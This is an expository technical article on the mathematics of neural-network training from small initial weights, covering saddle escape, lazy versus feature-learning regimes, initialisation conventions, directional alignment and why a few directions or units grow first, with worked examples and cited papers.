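# Small-initialisation analysis of neural-network training: why a few directions govern the early phase, and how that is bounded

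## Gradient flow, initialisation scale and what counts as small

Small-initialisation analysis is a branch of the mathematical theory of deep learning that studies how a neural network trains when some or all of its weights, the numbers adjusted in training, start close to zero. The error often hardly changes for a long time, then falls sharply, and this cycle may repeat several times. During the first flat stretch, the equations of training simplify and predict which features of the data the network will learn first. The order matters in practice because training stops when the computing budget runs out. Rawal and DeWeese (2026) point out in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* that the final model lacks whatever has not emerged by then.

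### Basic definitions

A neural network turns an input x, a list of numbers, into an output f(x) by alternating weighted sums with a fixed function σ, the activation. Much of the theory concerns the two-layer network

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x).

Each term is one hidden unit, or neuron, with a vector of input weights wⱼ and an output weight aⱼ. The number of neurons, m, is the width. A common activation is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. When σ(z) = z, the network is linear, meaning that its output is a linear function of x. The output still depends on products of weights, so training is still nonlinear.

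Training compares the network's outputs f(x) with known targets y. The difference y − f(x) is the residual, and the squared loss is half the average of the squared residual over the training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in steps, each of which moves the weights a short way against the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. As the step size shrinks to zero, the steps merge into a smooth curve that obeys the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss. This limit is called gradient flow, and theorists use it because they can analyse it with calculus.

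The norm ‖w‖ of a weight vector is its length, and its direction is w/‖w‖, the vector rescaled to length one. In a ReLU network, multiplying wⱼ by a positive number c changes its norm but not its direction, so the neuron's output is multiplied by c and the same inputs activate it. Multiplying aⱼ by c as well multiplies the neuron's contribution to the network's output by c². A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying every weight by c multiplies its output by cᴸ. For ReLU networks without bias terms, L is the number of layers.

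The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of pieces sₖuₖvₖᵀ. The uₖ are unit vectors perpendicular to each other, as are the vₖ, and the singular values sₖ are non-negative and in decreasing order. For a matrix of correlations between targets and inputs, each piece pairs an input pattern vₖ with an output pattern uₖ, and sₖ measures how strongly the two are correlated.

Order notation describes how a quantity shrinks with the initialisation scale δ. A quantity is O(δ²) if it is at most some constant times δ², Ω(δ²) if it is at least some positive constant times δ², and Θ(δ²), or "of order δ²", if it is both. The strength of a theorem can depend on which quantities affect these constants. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2024) lets them depend on the dataset but not on the number of neurons, so its bounds still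 hold as the width goes to infinity.

### A network with two weights

Most of what happens near zero is already visible in the network f(x) = abx, which has one input, one hidden unit and no activation. Suppose the target is y = sx with s positive, and scale the inputs so that x² averages one. The loss is then ½(s − ab)², and gradient flow gives

da/dt = b(s − ab),  db/dt = a(s − ab).

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) derived and solved this pair of equations in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. If a and b are both of order δ, the product ab, and therefore the output, is of order δ². The residual s − ab then differs from s by order δ², so the gradient components are close to −sb and −sa, which are of order δ. With s = 1 and a = b = 0.01, the output coefficient is 0.0001 and the gradient components have size 0.01. Replacing the residual with the target s changes the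 gradient by one part in ten thousand.

At a = b = 0 both right-hand sides vanish, so a network that starts exactly there never moves. This point is a saddle. Along the line a = b = c the loss is ½(s − c²)², which falls as c moves away from zero, while along a = −b = c it is ½(s + c²)², which rises. While the weights are small, the sum a + b grows like eˢᵗ and the difference a − b decays like e⁻ˢᵗ, so almost any start leaves the saddle along the line a = b. Only starts exactly on a = −b converge to the origin, and a random draw has probability zero of landing there.

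If a = b at the start, the product u = ab obeys du/dt = 2u(s − u) and follows an S-shaped curve. With s = 1 and both weights starting at 0.01, u takes about 4.6 units of time to reach half its final value. Starting the weights a hundred times smaller, at 0.0001, only doubles this time to 9.2. The climb from a tenth to nine tenths of the final value takes about 2.2 units in both cases. A smaller start therefore lengthens the plateau without changing the shape of the drop in loss that follows.

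Wider networks also have a saddle at the origin. In a two-layer network with σ(0) = 0, the gradient for aⱼ contains the factor σ(wⱼ·x) and the gradient for wⱼ contains the factor aⱼ, so both gradients are zero when all the weights are zero. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes the origin as the critical point at which every neuron is dormant. The estimate of the residual also extends to wider networks. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) shows that in networks linear in their first-layer weights, the matrix that drives training equals the correlation between targets and inputs, up to a term of order δ². In linear networks, when the inputs are uncorrelated and of equal variance and the starting weights line up with the singular vectors of that correlation matrix,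 Saxe and colleagues' equations split into independent copies of the two-weight system abx, one for each singular value.

Depth changes the saddle's shape. In f(x) = abcx, the loss near zero is approximately ½s² − s·abc, which has no quadratic term. In general, L layers with weights of order δ give an output of order δᴸ and a gradient of order δᴸ⁻¹. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinction in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*. At depth two the origin is a strict saddle, with a direction of downward curvature. At greater depth it is degenerate, because the curvature vanishes along with the gradient, so a deeper network leaves the origin much more slowly. This assumes that the zero function is not already the best fit. If s were 0 in the example, the origin would be a minimum and the weights would not grow.

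### Lazy and feature-learning training

A start near zero is one end of a range, and the lazy regime is the other. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) defines this regime by comparing the training of the network with the training of its first-order Taylor expansion in the weights around their starting values. The two training paths always agree at first. Training is lazy if they stay close until the end, in which case a linear model with fixed features could have done the same as the network.

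An equivalent description uses the tangent kernel, which measures the similarity between two inputs by taking the gradient of the output with respect to the weights at each input and computing the inner product of the two gradients. This kernel hardly changes during training in the lazy regime, but changes substantially and adapts to the data in the feature-learning regime, also called the rich or active regime.

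For abx the kernel is (a² + b²)xx′, and gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. Take s = 1 again. If the weights start at a = b = 0.01, they end at a = b = 1, and the kernel grows by a factor of ten thousand. If they start at a = 10 and b = 0, they end near 10.0005 and 0.1, and the kernel's coefficient only rises from 100 to about 100.02. Both networks start with an output at or near zero and end with the same function, but their initial weights differ in size, so a small initial output alone does not indicate feature learning.

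Chizat and colleagues turn the comparison into a criterion. Training is lazy when

κ = (distance from initial output to target) × (second derivative) / (first derivative)²

is much smaller than one, with both derivatives taken with respect to the weights. In the example κ = |s − ab|/(a² + b²), which is about 5,000 for the small start and 0.01 for the large one. In a network homogeneous of degree L, multiplying the starting weights by c divides κ by c to the power L, provided the initial output stays bounded. Raising the scale thus pushes a network towards lazy training and lowering it pushes the other way. The criterion is sufficient and no more: training can be lazy even when κ is large.

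The choice of regime affects what the network learns. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) shows this for a linear model whose coefficients are differences of squared weights. Paired weights start equal, so the output is zero even though the weights are away from the saddle. When examples are scarce, many coefficient vectors fit the data. Training from a large start leads to the one with the smallest sum of squares, while training from a vanishing start leads to the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours solutions with few non-zero entries. If only r of d true coefficients are non-zero, the vanishing start needs on the order of r log d examples, compared with order d for the large, lazy start. However, the start may have to be exponentially small to get close to the vanishing limit, whereas a moderately large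 one already behaves lazily. Experiments meant to test the small regime may therefore fall between the two.

Chizat and colleagues' own experiments are also evidence against lazy training as the reason neural networks work well in practice. Two-layer ReLU networks trained on data from a three-neuron network did worse on new data as the variance of their initial weights increased, and standard convolutional networks for images were less accurate when trained in the lazy regime.

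### Conventions for "small"

Whether a weight counts as small depends on the number of neurons in the network. A typical weight of 0.01 is small in a two-layer network with ten neurons, but with a million neurons it puts the network in the lazy regime, because the output sums a million terms. Papers account for this in different ways, so their theorems cannot be compared without first comparing their conventions.

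Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, draw the weights at random once and multiply them all by a common factor. In their example, the fitted function still changed as the factor fell from 0.8 to 0.2, and at 0.1 and below it consisted of straight pieces. Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), who study the token embeddings of language models in *Context Staircase*, instead set the size of the weights as a power of the width.

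| Convention | Weights at the start | What "small" means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common factor | A fixed random draw times δ | δ → 0 at fixed width | Maennel and colleagues |
| Width-corrected factor | A random draw times δ/√m | δ below a threshold that does not depend on m | Boursier and Flammarion |
| Width exponent | Standard deviation (number of inputs to the layer)^(−γ) | γ above ½ | Yao and colleagues |
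| Some layers only | First r layers at scale δ, the others at scale one | δ → 0 in those r layers | Rawal and DeWeese |

The threshold is γ = ½ because a sum of m independent terms, each of size m^(−γ), has a typical size of m^(½−γ). At γ = ½ a layer roughly preserves the strength of its input signal, and at larger γ it weakens the signal. With 1,000 inputs and γ = 0.8, each layer reduces the signal to about an eighth. Common defaults, such as the LeCun and He schemes, use γ = ½, which is the boundary of the small regime.

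The width-corrected factor δ/√m also corresponds to γ = ½ when δ is constant, and δ then measures how far below the edge a particular network starts. A network of 10,000 neurons with δ = 0.01 has weights of size 0.0001, which is γ = 1 in the exponent convention. The two descriptions differ only when the width changes. A constant δ keeps the combined size of the weights fixed, while a constant γ above ½ makes it shrink toward zero as the network widens.

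The definition of γ also varies between papers, which matters when comparing their thresholds. Jacot and colleagues apply it to the variance, so their threshold is 1. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the product of the two layers' scales, which also gives a threshold of 1 when both layers have the same scale. All of these thresholds correspond to weights of size 1/√width. Luo and colleagues trained 1,000 neurons on four data points. At γ = 0.5, by their definition, the weights ended close to where they began, while at γ = 1.75 the active neurons had gathered at a few orientations.

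Jacot and colleagues explain the threshold in deep linear networks geometrically. As the width grows, weights initialised above the threshold start very close to a global minimum, a point of lowest possible loss, and far from any saddle. Below the threshold, the reverse is true. In their four-layer networks of width 10, 100 and 1,000, the plateaus below the threshold grew longer with width, while those at the threshold were equally long at widths 100 and 1,000.

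Making only some layers small changes the problem more than the other conventions do. In the model abx with a = 1 and b = δ, the gradient for b is close to −s, which is not small, and there is no nearby saddle to escape. With r small layers, the output is of order δʳ, so the number of small layers rather than the total depth determines how the waiting time depends on δ.

### Origins of the method

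Researchers studied training plateaus well before deep learning. Rawal and DeWeese trace this work to statistical-physics studies from 1995, in which hidden units took a long time to specialise. Zhang and colleagues build on Fukumizu and Amari, who showed in 2000 that the stationary points of a narrow network reappear inside wider ones. In 2013, Saxe and colleagues derived a formula for the training of deep linear networks, which matched simulations from small random weights reasonably well, even for a network with a nonlinear activation. Maennel and colleagues turned to ReLU networks in 2018, arguing that weight vectors turn towards a finite set of directions before the loss falls. Their argument was heuristic and assumed infinitely small weights. Rigorous proofs followed for particular types of dataset, such as those with orthogonal or positively correlated inputs. Boursier and Flammarion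 then proved alignment for general datasets, under some technical conditions, with a definite time and a non-zero initialisation scale. By their account, two concurrent papers, by Kumar and Haupt and by Tsoy and Konstantinov, reached related results without bounding how small the weights must be. More recently, *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses how deep ReLU networks leave the origin, and Rawal and DeWeese do the same for deep networks with smooth activations.

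## The leading-order equation near zero weights

In the two-weight network abx, replacing the residual with the target changed the gradient by one part in ten thousand. The same replacement works for any homogeneous network, and a change of units shows exactly what it leaves out. *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Kumar and Haupt, 2024) carries out the analysis for degree 2, and *Early Directional Convergence in Deep Homogeneous Neural Networks for Small Initializations* (Kumar and Haupt, 2024) extends it to every degree above 2.

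### Rescaling the weights and the clock

Collect all the weights in one vector w. Let H(w) be the list of the network's outputs on the training inputs, y the list of targets, and J(w) the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each weight. Take the loss to be half the sum of the squared residuals; using a sum instead of an average only changes the unit of time. Gradient flow from δ times a fixed unit vector w₀ is then

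dw/dt = J(w)ᵀ(y − H(w)),  w(0) = δw₀.

Differentiating the homogeneity relation H(cw) = cᴸH(w) with respect to w gives J(cw) = cᴸ⁻¹J(w). Weights of size δ therefore move at a speed of order δᴸ⁻¹ and need a time of about δ/δᴸ⁻¹ = 1/δᴸ⁻² to change by a noticeable fraction of themselves. This suggests measuring weights in multiples of δ and time in multiples of 1/δᴸ⁻², so define

s(t) = w(t/δᴸ⁻²)/δ,

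where s stands for the rescaled weights from here on. By the chain rule, ds/dt is dw/dt divided by δᴸ⁻¹. Substituting w = δs and pulling out the powers of δ gives

ds/dt = J(δs)ᵀ(y − H(δs))/δᴸ⁻¹ = J(s)ᵀ(y − δᴸH(s)),  s(0) = w₀.

The factors in front have cancelled, and the starting point no longer depends on δ. The only remaining dependence on δ is through the term δᴸH(s) inside the residual.

The three-weight network f(x) = abcx illustrates the cancellation. For the target y = x, with x² averaging one, da/dt = bc(1 − abc). Substituting a = δA, b = δB, c = δC and τ = δt gives dA/dτ = BC(1 − δ³ABC), where A, B and C have initial values of order one. If δ = 0.01, the correction δ³ABC is a millionth of ABC.

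Dropping the correction leaves the leading-order equation

du/dt = J(u)ᵀy,  u(0) = w₀.

Since δ does not appear in the leading-order equation, a single solution u describes every sufficiently small start in the direction w₀. At time t, the true weights are approximately δ·u(δᴸ⁻²t). Kumar and Haupt prove that s stays as close to u as desired over a fixed stretch of rescaled time if δ is small enough and u stays finite. The approximation eventually has to fail, because δᴸH(s) is as large as the target once s has grown to order 1/δ, which is when w reaches order one.

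*Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) derives the same powers of δ differently, by expanding the average loss as a power series in time for models that fit a table of numbers with sums of products of L weights. A term in tᵏ that involves only the target has the factor δᴸ·(δᴸ⁻²)ᵏ, so time appears in these terms only as δᴸ⁻²t. Each use of the model's own output multiplies the term by another δᴸ. The paper does not prove that the series converges in general. The terms also depend on the sizes of the table and the model, and when those sizes grow along with 1/δ, other terms can dominate and training can become lazy. When the sizes are fixed and δ goes to zero, the expansion agrees with the rescaling argument.

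### The correlation function

The right-hand side of the leading-order equation is the gradient of

N(u) = yᵀH(u) = y₁f(x₁; u) + … + yₙf(xₙ; u),

the inner product of the targets with the network's outputs. Kumar and Haupt call it the neural correlation function. Its role is also visible in the loss itself, which expands to

½‖y − H(w)‖² = ½‖y‖² − N(w) + ½‖H(w)‖².

For weights of size δ, the correlation N(w) is of order δᴸ and the last term is of order δ²ᴸ. Near zero, gradient descent on the loss is therefore approximately gradient ascent on N. Early training increases the agreement between the network's outputs and the targets, while the penalty for large outputs is still negligible.

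N has no maximum, because doubling the weights multiplies it by 2ᴸ. Its values on the unit sphere, where it depends only on direction, distinguish one part of weight space from another. For abx with target y = x, N = ab, which equals ½ sin 2φ at the point (cos φ, sin φ) on the unit circle. This is largest along a = b, the line along which the weights left the saddle, and smallest along a = −b, the line along which they shrank towards it.

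The leading-order equation depends on the loss only through its derivative with respect to the output, evaluated at output zero, so using a different loss changes the equation little. The logistic loss, common in classification with targets of +1 and −1, replaces y with y/2, so the weights follow the same path at half the speed.

When the network is a sum of neurons, N is also a sum, with one term per neuron that depends only on that neuron's weights. Neurons affect each other only through the residual, which has not yet changed during the early phase, so they evolve independently. A layer of a thousand neurons therefore behaves like a thousand copies of one small system with different initial weights.

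This piece of N is what Kunin and colleagues call the utility of a neuron. For a neuron with weights w and output fⱼ(x; w), they define

U(w) = average over x of fⱼ(x; w)·r(x),

where r is the residual left by the neurons that are already active. Before any neuron is active, r equals y, and the utility is the neuron's share of N divided by the number of examples. After some neurons have grown, the definition still applies to those that are small, with the remaining error in place of the target. Kumar and Haupt reach the same replacement from the other side. They consider a saddle at which some weights are large and the rest are zero, and where the output splits into a part from each group. Started close enough to such a saddle, the small weights climb the correlation function of the residual there, and the large ones barely move. The leading-order equation thus describes later plateaus as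 well as the first one. Kunin and colleagues build an algorithm for the whole of training on this reuse.

In ReLU networks, the gradient jumps where an input switches a neuron on or off, and the leading-order equation can then have several solutions from one starting point. In Kumar and Haupt's example, N = u₁|u₂| started at (1, 0), the weights may stay there for any length of time and then leave, so no fixed waiting time guarantees that they have settled on a direction. Their theorem for degree 2 excludes such starting points. In the example these fill only a half-line, which a random start would miss, but Kumar and Haupt consider it difficult to prove that they are equally rare in two-layer ReLU networks. Their theorem for higher degrees requires a gradient without jumps, so it covers deep linear networks and activations such as the squared ReLU, but not deep ReLU networks.

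### Direction and norm

Write w as its norm ‖w‖ times its direction ŵ. The motion splits into two equations once one more property of homogeneous functions is available. Differentiating N(cw) = cᴸN(w) with respect to c, and then setting c = 1, gives w·∇N(w) = L·N(w), which is Euler's identity. It states that the outward part of the gradient is fixed by the value of N. The rest of the gradient turns the vector. With P denoting the projection that removes the component along ŵ, the two equations are

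dŵ/dt = ‖w‖ᴸ⁻² P∇N(ŵ),

d‖w‖/dt = L‖w‖ᴸ⁻¹ N(ŵ).

A direction ŵ stops turning when ∇N(ŵ) is parallel to ŵ, which makes ŵ a stationary point of N on the unit sphere. The norm grows if N(ŵ) is positive and shrinks if it is negative. Kumar and Haupt show that, for any solution of the leading-order equation, either the direction converges to a stationary point where N is not negative or the weights shrink to zero.

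Kunin and colleagues derive the same two equations for a single neuron, with the utility in place of N. They conclude from the powers L − 2 and L − 1 that a small neuron turns much faster than it grows. This is right for the absolute change in the norm, but a norm of 0.01 that increases by 0.01 has doubled. The relative rate of growth is the derivative of the logarithm of the norm,

d log‖w‖/dt = L‖w‖ᴸ⁻² N(ŵ),

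which contains the same power of ‖w‖ as the equation for the direction. At degree 2 that power is zero, and both rates are of order one however small the weights are. Turning has no head start over growth in this sense.

Alignment still finishes before growth. The direction has to turn through a fixed angle, which takes a time independent of δ, while the norm has to grow by a factor of about 1/δ, which at degree 2 takes a time proportional to log(1/δ).

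The network abx with target y = x shows how quickly the weights align compared with how quickly they grow. If training starts at a = δ and b = 0, the weights are initially 45 degrees from the line a = b. While they are small, a + b = δeᵗ and a − b = δe⁻ᵗ, so the tangent of the remaining angle is e⁻²ᵗ. After two units of time, the angle is about one degree for every δ, and the norm has grown about fivefold. With δ = 0.01, the norm is then only 0.05, and it reaches 0.1 at time 2.65, when the angle is 0.3 degrees. With δ = 0.05, the norm reaches 0.1 at time 1.03, when the angle is still 7 degrees. The weights can therefore align before they grow large, but at degree 2 the time available for alignment increases only logarithmically in 1/δ, and a moderately small start leaves alignment incomplete.

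Dividing the equation for the direction by the one for the logarithm of the norm removes time altogether:

dŵ/d log‖w‖ = P∇N(ŵ)/(L·N(ŵ)).

For every degree, as long as N(ŵ) is positive, how far a weight vector has turned depends only on the factor by which it has grown. In abx, each tenfold growth of the norm reduces a small remaining angle about a hundredfold. The same is true of abcx near the direction a = b = c, because gradient flow keeps a² − b² and b² − c² constant while the weights grow. Greater depth slows both turning and growth in training time by the factor 1/δᴸ⁻², but it does not by itself produce more alignment for the same amount of growth.

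For the degree-2 case, Kumar and Haupt trained a network of 20 squared-ReLU neurons with fixed output weights on 50 points in the plane, starting from weights with standard deviation 0.00001. After 50,000 small steps, the loss had hardly changed and the norm of the weights was still small, but the neurons' angles had converged to stationary points of the correlation function. In their degree-3 experiment, with trainable output weights and δ = 0.05, the norm had also grown only by a constant factor by the time the direction converged.

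### How long the norm takes to grow

Once the direction has settled, only the norm equation is left, and it has the form

dw/dt = Γwᴸ⁻¹,

where w is now a single positive number and Γ a positive constant. The chain f(x) = w₁w₂…w_L·x with equal weights gives the same equation. Its exact form is dw/dt = (Γ − wᴸ)wᴸ⁻¹, where Γ is the correlation between input and target. The term left out, w²ᴸ⁻¹, is smaller than the one kept by a factor wᴸ/Γ.

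At L = 2 the solution is the exponential w = δe^(Γt). For L above 2, moving the powers of w to one side and integrating gives

1/δᴸ⁻² − 1/wᴸ⁻² = (L − 2)Γt.

Setting w equal to a threshold h gives the waiting time. The table uses Γ = 1 and h = 0.1. Its last column shows how much of the waiting time from δ = 0.01 passes before the weight doubles to 0.02.

| Degree L | Time from δ to h | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.001 | Part spent doubling |
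|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | log(h/δ)/Γ | 2.3 | 4.6 | 30% |
| 3 | (1/δ − 1/h)/Γ | 90 | 990 | 56% |
| 4 | (1/δ² − 1/h²)/(2Γ) | 4,950 | 499,950 | 76% |

Doubling Γ halves every entry. Dividing δ by ten adds 2.3 units of time at degree 2, but multiplies the waiting time by 11 at degree 3 and by about 100 at degree 4. Rawal and DeWeese use these formulas as the model case for deep nonlinear networks, where the number of small layers replaces L.

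The threshold h matters at degree 2 but hardly at all at higher degrees. Raising h from 0.1 to 1 doubles the time from 2.3 to 4.6 for L = 2, but only increases it from 4,950 to 4,999.5 for L = 4. This is because growth above degree 2 speeds up so sharply that the solution of the leading-order equation becomes infinite at a finite time, 1/((L − 2)Γδᴸ⁻²), which is 100 for L = 3 and 5,000 for L = 4. The real network's weights stay finite because its residual shrinks as its output approaches the target. But the plateau still ends abruptly, after the weights have spent nearly all of it within a small multiple of their starting size.

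The formulas assume that the neuron's direction has settled. If it is still turning, Γ varies with time, and its integral over time replaces Γt. Kunin and colleagues use this version, in which a neuron becomes active when the time integral of L times its utility on the unit sphere reaches log(1/‖w(0)‖) for L = 2, or (1/‖w(0)‖ᴸ⁻² − 1)/(L − 2) for L > 2. A neuron that starts in a low-utility direction takes longer to begin growing quickly.

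The degree can differ from the number of layers. With the squared ReLU, a two-layer network is homogeneous of degree 3 and a three-layer network of degree 7, because each squaring doubles the degree accumulated so far. By the scalar law, the wait in the three-layer case grows like 1/δ⁵.

### Activations that are not homogeneous

Many activations that are not homogeneous, such as tanh and the SiLU, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), are nearly homogeneous close to zero. The Taylor series of tanh is z − z³/3 + …, so at z = 0.01 it differs from z by about one part in 30,000. Near zero, any smooth activation with σ(0) = 0 is approximately the lowest-order non-zero term of its Taylor series, a constant times zᵖ. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025), a review of the clustering of weight vectors, calls p the multiplicity of the activation. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer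 Neural Networks* (2023) lists tanh and the SiLU with multiplicity 1 and z·tanh(z) with multiplicity 2.

A neuron aσ(w·x) in a two-layer network is then approximately a constant times a(w·x)ᵖ, which is homogeneous of degree p + 1, so everything derived above applies with L = p + 1. Only the data statistic that drives the growth depends on p. The two lowest cases, up to constants and with averages in place of sums, are as follows.

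- For p = 1, the correlation function is a·(w·v), where v is the average of yx. The leading-order equation is da/dt = w·v and dw/dt = av, which is linear, so the wait is logarithmic in 1/δ.
- For p = 2, it is a·wᵀMw, where M is the average of y·xxᵀ, a matrix of correlations between the target and products of two inputs. The equation becomes da/dt = wᵀMw and dw/dt = 2aMw, and the wait grows like 1/δ.

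A two-layer network of tanh neurons therefore starts out like a linear network, as Zhang and colleagues point out, while one with the activation z·tanh(z) starts out like a quadratic network. In a deep network with an activation of multiplicity 1, each layer contributes the constant σ′(0), and to leading order the network behaves like a deep linear network driven by the same vector v.

The formulas also suggest how many directions the input weights can settle on. For p = 1, a·(w·v) is largest when w points along v if a is positive, and against v if a is negative, so there are two opposite directions. For p = 2, a neuron with positive a turns towards plus or minus the eigenvector of M with the largest positive eigenvalue, and a neuron with negative a turns towards plus or minus the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue. That makes four directions if M has eigenvalues of both signs.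 *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* reports experiments that suggest a general maximum of 2p, and gives a theoretical analysis for p = 1 in any dimension and for all p when the input is one-dimensional. In its illustration, 100 neurons learn the function sin(x), starting from weights of about 0.0001. Early in training, the tanh neurons lie along one pair of opposite directions and the z·tanh(z) neurons lie along two pairs.

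Zhang and colleagues add a condition to the Taylor rule, which is that the statistic for the lowest-order term must be nonzero. Suppose a SiLU neuron aσ(wx) has a standard normal input x and the target y = x² − 1. The SiLU expands to z/2 + z²/4 + …, but the average of yx is zero, so the linear term contributes nothing to the correlation. The average of yx² is 2, so the quadratic term dominates and the correlation function is approximately aw²/2. The time the weights stay near zero then grows like 1/δ, whereas it would grow logarithmically if the linear term contributed. The approximation is also less accurate than in that case. The neuron's output is still mostly linear, awx/2, so the omitted term ½‖H‖² has degree 4 and is smaller than the correlation by only one factor of δ.

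With a finite dataset the average of yx is rarely exactly zero, and its effect depends on its size relative to the weights. For 10,000 random examples of this target, its size is typically about 0.03. The linear and quadratic terms of the correlation are then equally large at w ≈ 0.03. A network whose weight starts at 0.01 first follows the accidental linear correlation in its sample, and the quadratic term exceeds the linear one only after the weight has tripled. For targets built from several features, the average can also be near zero because the features' contributions to v are vectors and may cancel. Rawal and DeWeese assume that exact cancellation does not occur, and their escape law holds only when v is non-zero.

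## Why a few directions or units outgrow the rest

While the weights are small, every neuron in a layer follows the same leading-order equation independently of the others. The first drop in the loss often involves very few neurons or directions, although the equation does not obviously limit either. Zhang and colleagues trace this to two mechanisms. In some architectures, all the units (neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads) grow together, but mainly along the directions in which inputs and targets are most strongly correlated. In others, one unit grows while the rest stay near zero. The mechanism depends on whether the network is linear or quadratic in a unit's input weights.

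### Separation between directions

Take a two-layer linear network with several outputs, so that each unit has a vector of input weights w and a vector of output weights a. The leading-order equation for every unit is

da/dt = Sw,  dw/dt = Sᵀa,

where S is the average of yxᵀ, the matrix of correlations between targets and inputs.

The unit's components along the k-th pair of singular vectors of S, uₖ·a and vₖ·w, behave like the two weights of abx near its saddle, with sₖ in place of s. Their sum grows like exp(sₖt), and their difference decays. Each singular direction therefore has its own growth rate, which is the same in every unit.

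If all components start at size δ, the top one reaches size one at time t = log(1/δ)/s₁. By then the k-th has grown by a factor exp(sₖt) = δ^(−sₖ/s₁), so its size is

δ^(1−sₖ/s₁).

For example, if s₁ = 2, s₂ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, the top direction reaches size one at t ≈ 4.6. By then the second has grown only a hundredfold, to 10⁻². Its share of the network's output is even smaller, about 10⁻⁴, because the output multiplies the weights of the two layers. If s₂ is 1.8 instead, the second direction reaches about 0.4 in the same time, and its share of the output is about 0.16. Keeping the second direction down to 10⁻² would then require δ = 10⁻²⁰.

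| s₂/s₁ | Second direction, δ = 10⁻² | δ = 10⁻⁴ | δ = 10⁻⁸ | δ needed for 10⁻² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 10⁻²⁰ |

A smaller initialisation always sharpens the separation, but when the singular values are close, it must be much smaller to make much difference. If the largest singular value occurs r times, the r corresponding directions grow together and the exponent involves the next smaller value instead. Zhang and colleagues prove this form of the result for random Gaussian initialisations. Whether only a few directions dominate therefore depends as much on the data's spectrum as on the initialisation.

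The exponent comes from applying the leading-order equation until the first direction reaches size one, but the residual has already changed by then. When the first direction reaches a smaller threshold h, the ratio of the second direction's size to the first's is (δ/h)^(1−s₂/s₁). In the first example, stopping at h = 0.1 gives a ratio of about 3% instead of 1%.

The units of measurement also affect the gaps between singular values. Suppose a network has to copy two uncorrelated inputs, with standard deviations 1 and 0.7, to two outputs. The singular values are the variances, 1 and 0.49, so the network learns the first input noticeably faster. If both inputs are rescaled to variance 1, the singular values are equal and the network learns both inputs together. With a single output, S has only one row and so only one non-zero singular value. All other components of the weights stay at order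 δ, however the inputs are scaled.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at gaps in real data. They trained two-layer linear networks with 1,000 neurons to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, starting from weights with standard deviation 10⁻⁶. The loss had two plateaus. A singular value of S governed the first, and a singular value of S with the first learned output pattern projected out governed the second. For the digits 0 and 1, these values were 4.20 and 3.90. For 3 and 5, which look more alike, they were 4.62 and 1.38, and the second plateau was much longer. In both cases, only two of the first-layer weight matrix's 784 singular values grew noticeably.

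Depth can strengthen the separation. In a three-layer linear network whose starting weights already line up with the singular vectors, each direction follows the degree-3 growth law, 1/δ − 1/w = sₖt. When the first direction grows large, at t ≈ 1/(s₁δ), the second has only reached δ/(1 − s₂/s₁). For s₂/s₁ = 0.9 and δ = 10⁻⁴, that is 0.001, compared with 0.4 at depth two. The added depth also makes the plateau longer.

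### Separation between units

In the two-layer linear network, every unit's component along the top direction grows exponentially by the same factor, so a unit that starts with twice as much as another still has twice as much at the end. For one unit to grow relative to the others, growth must be faster than exponential, which happens when the network is quadratic in a unit's input weights.

One such network has neurons of the form a(w·x)². Another is linear self-attention, a simplified version of the attention layers in language models. An attention head uses query and key weights to compare positions in a sequence, and value weights to pass on information. Standard attention normalises the comparison scores with a softmax function, which the linear version omits. Without the softmax, the head's output contains the product of the query and key weights, so it is quadratic in the two taken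 together.

The simplest example is the degree-3 growth law with its constant set to one,

dw/dt = w²,  with solution w(t) = 1/(1/w(0) − t).

The weight becomes infinite at t = 1/w(0), so a unit that starts half as large takes twice as long. Suppose the leader starts at δ and another unit at cδ, with c below one. The leader reaches size one at t = 1/δ − 1. At that moment the other unit has size

1/((1/c − 1)/δ + 1) ≈ cδ/(1 − c).

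With δ = 10⁻⁴ and c = 0.9, the follower has grown tenfold, to about 0.0009, while the leader has grown ten thousandfold. A small lead matters far more for units than for directions in the two-layer linear network, where a ten per cent difference in singular values left the second direction at 0.4 from the same δ. The size of a unit's lead affects only the constant in front of δ, whereas the gap between singular values determines the power of δ.

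A real unit has several weights, and the data still influence which way it grows. As derived earlier, the input weights of the neuron a(w·x)² follow dw/dt = 2aMw, where M is the average of y·xxᵀ.

Let wₖ be the component of w along the eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λₖ. Then d log|wₖ|/dt = 2aλₖ, and dividing the equations for two components removes both time and a:

wₖ(t)/wₖ(0) = (w₁(t)/w₁(0))^(λₖ/λ₁).

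Here λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue if a is positive, and the most negative one if a is negative. When w₁ reaches size one, wₖ is of order δ^(1−λₖ/λ₁) for eigenvalues of the same sign, the same exponent as in the linear network. The eigenvalues therefore determine the relative sizes of the components within the unit that outgrows the others, and the starting weights determine which unit that is. If the leading eigenvalues are equal, that unit points along its initial mixture of the corresponding directions, but it still outgrows the other units.

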